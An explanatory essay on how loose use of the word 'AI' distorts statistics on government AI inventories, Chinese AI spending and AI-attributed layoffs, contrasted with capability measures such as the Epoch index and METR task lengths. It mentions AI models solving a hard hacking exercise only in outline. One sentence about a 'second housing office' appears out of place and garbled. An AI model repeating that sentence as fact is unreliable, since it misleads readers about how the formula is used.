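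A 2025 GAO report found that the AI uses listed by 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 32 to 282. The growth in generative AI is probably mostly real, because agencies had only just gained access to good models and officials are unlikely to mistake ordinary software for generative AI. The remaining increase of 289 is harder to interpret. It could reflect new systems, old systems reported for the first time, or old systems newly labeled as AI.

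The lists are a poor guide to military strength because they leave out national security systems, and the Defense Department doesn't have to list its uses one by one. The White House also excludes software that only follows human-defined rules, which removes weapons like the Phalanx. A foreign analyst would learn more from the inventories about administrative tasks, such as sorting mail, than about how the US government chooses targets.

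American estimates of China's AI spending have a similar problem. In 2018 an Air Force general, VeraLinn Jamieson, estimated that total spending on AI systems in China had been $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. People often repeated such figures as if they measured the Chinese government's investment in research. In December 2019, Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold of CSET provisionally estimated that Chinese public spending on AI research and development in 2018 was $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion, including $0.3 billion to $2.7 billion for defense. The total was roughly comparable to American public spending and far below the tens of billions often cited.

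The gap came partly from Jamieson's figure not being limited to research or to government, and partly from treating announcements as spending. Chinese cities had declared AI funds worth many billions of dollars, but such funds often raise less than their target and pay out the money over many years. Local officials also had a reason to describe a project as AI after the central government made AI a national priority in 2017.

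Later estimates differ just as widely. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts from the Chinese military's public purchasing records and estimated that the military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI systems. That method misses secret contracts and depends on how the public ones label the equipment. In 2025 analysts at Bank of America forecast that the Chinese government's capital spending on AI would reach up to $56 billion that year. That is about seven times CSET's upper estimate for 2018, but the bank counted investment such as data centers, while CSET's 2018 estimate counted research. Spending very probably grew a lot, but these two figures can't establish by how much.

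### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, counts the job cuts US employers announce and records the reasons they give. Employers attributed 54,836 cuts to AI in 2025, about 4.5% of the 1.2 million announced. More than half of the AI cuts came in October.

Employers can have reasons to attribute job cuts to AI when AI didn't cause them. "We are adopting AI" sounds better to investors than "we hired too many people" or "customers are leaving". Amazon announced about 14,000 cuts that October in a message that also described how AI was transforming business. Two days later its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now". If a statistician attributed the cuts to AI because of the announcement, they would make up 45% of all cuts attributed to AI that month.

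The count also depends on how job cuts are categorized. Through September 2025, Challenger had recorded 17,375 cuts under AI and 20,219 under "technological update". Outsiders cannot tell how many cuts in the second category involved AI, so the true total for those months could have been more than twice the headline figure, or less than it. Some employers may prefer the vaguer term because they fear a backlash. In 2025, New York added a box to its layoff notices for companies to tick if automation was a cause, and no company ticked it in the first months.

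American employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so the 54,836 job cuts attributed to AI in 2025 would be about 0.3% of a year's total, even if every AI label was correct. This comparison is a little unfair, because most small employers never announce their cuts and nobody asks them for a reason.

Economists can estimate AI's effect on jobs without relying on employers' public explanations for job cuts. *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, used payroll records to compare occupations by how many of their tasks AI can do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones after late 2022. Other causes could explain part of this, such as higher interest rates, which hit software companies especially hard.

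### Measuring capability without the word

People who forecast AI capabilities rarely start from these counts. They mostly measure particular models, so they don't need to decide whether the software is AI.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Benchmarks differ in difficulty, and no model has taken all of them, so a plain average would be unfair to a model that took the hard ones. Epoch instead estimates a capability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* and slope *α* for each benchmark, so that

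expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The second housing office used this curve to turn a sum into a probability. With an invented slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 150, a model at 150 would score 50%, one at 160 would score 73% and one at 170 would score 88%. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, is at 130 and GPT-5, a 2025 model, is at 150.

METR, a group that tests AI models, measures task length instead. It records how long skilled people take to complete tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a logistic regression to find the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 METR reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

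A third approach is to estimate how much computation was used to train a model. Epoch has found that this amount grew more than fourfold a year for leading models. Forecasters can then ask how long investors, chip factories and power stations could sustain that growth.

None of these numbers would change if a company renamed its product, but they have other weaknesses. A model's training data may have included a benchmark's answers. By early 2026 METR had so few long tasks that its estimate of one leading model's limit ranged from several hours to several days. Developers often keep their training computation secret, and more efficient methods can improve a model without more computation. A high score also doesn't establish that a model is useful in an office, where instructions are vaguer and mistakes cost money.

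Wording can still affect forecasts that are based on opinion. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines could fully automate every occupation, and that forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. The two achievements are very similar, but the forecasts are 69 years apart, a larger gap than most disagreements between forecasters. Neither date is a good guide to what researchers expect today.

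Counting ordinary software as AI seems to distort statistics on adoption and threats much more than serious forecasts of capability. But forecasts of how quickly AI will change the economy depend on adoption figures, so errors in those figures carry over. A government judging whether a rival is catching up may also give an inflated spending figure the same weight as a sound benchmark score. Threat statistics can influence government spending on AI, which affects later capability. Nobody seems to have traced a bad capability forecast back to a mislabeled count, though few people have looked.

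### Mistaking progress for hype

A reader who has seen several inflated figures may start to discount all of them. The correction formula can also discount a figure too much. In the starting case, the true share is 5% and the reported share is 9.25%. A skeptic who assumes that people wrongly label 15% of non-AI cases as AI, when they mislabel only 5%, will calculate a true share of (9.25 − 15) / (90 − 15), or about minus 8%. A negative share is impossible, so the skeptic should question the assumption, but may be tempted to conclude that the data contain no AI.

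Anyone who dismissed AI-assisted hacking as a marketing story in November 2025 would have been badly unprepared for the autumn of 2026. They would have had good reasons, though, because the best-known statistic had been discredited and the best-known specimen had come from a university.

Skepticism can mislead forecasters even when no label is involved. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI score on a benchmark of competition mathematics problems by the middle of 2022. Although they knew exactly what they were predicting, their median prediction was about 13%, far below the actual score of 50%.

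Direct tests offer some protection against both errors. On 1 December 2026 the NCSC told organizations to reassess their risk after two AI models solved the hardest hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the exercise contained no planted flaw, so the models had to find a real way in. The exercise didn't measure how many criminals have such models or what share of attacks will use them, but a loose definition of "AI attack" can't have produced the result. Defenders also need not wait for a reliable percentage. The NCSC said in November that ordinary good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen, so a company that fixes its known weaknesses now will have lost little if the true share turns out to be small.
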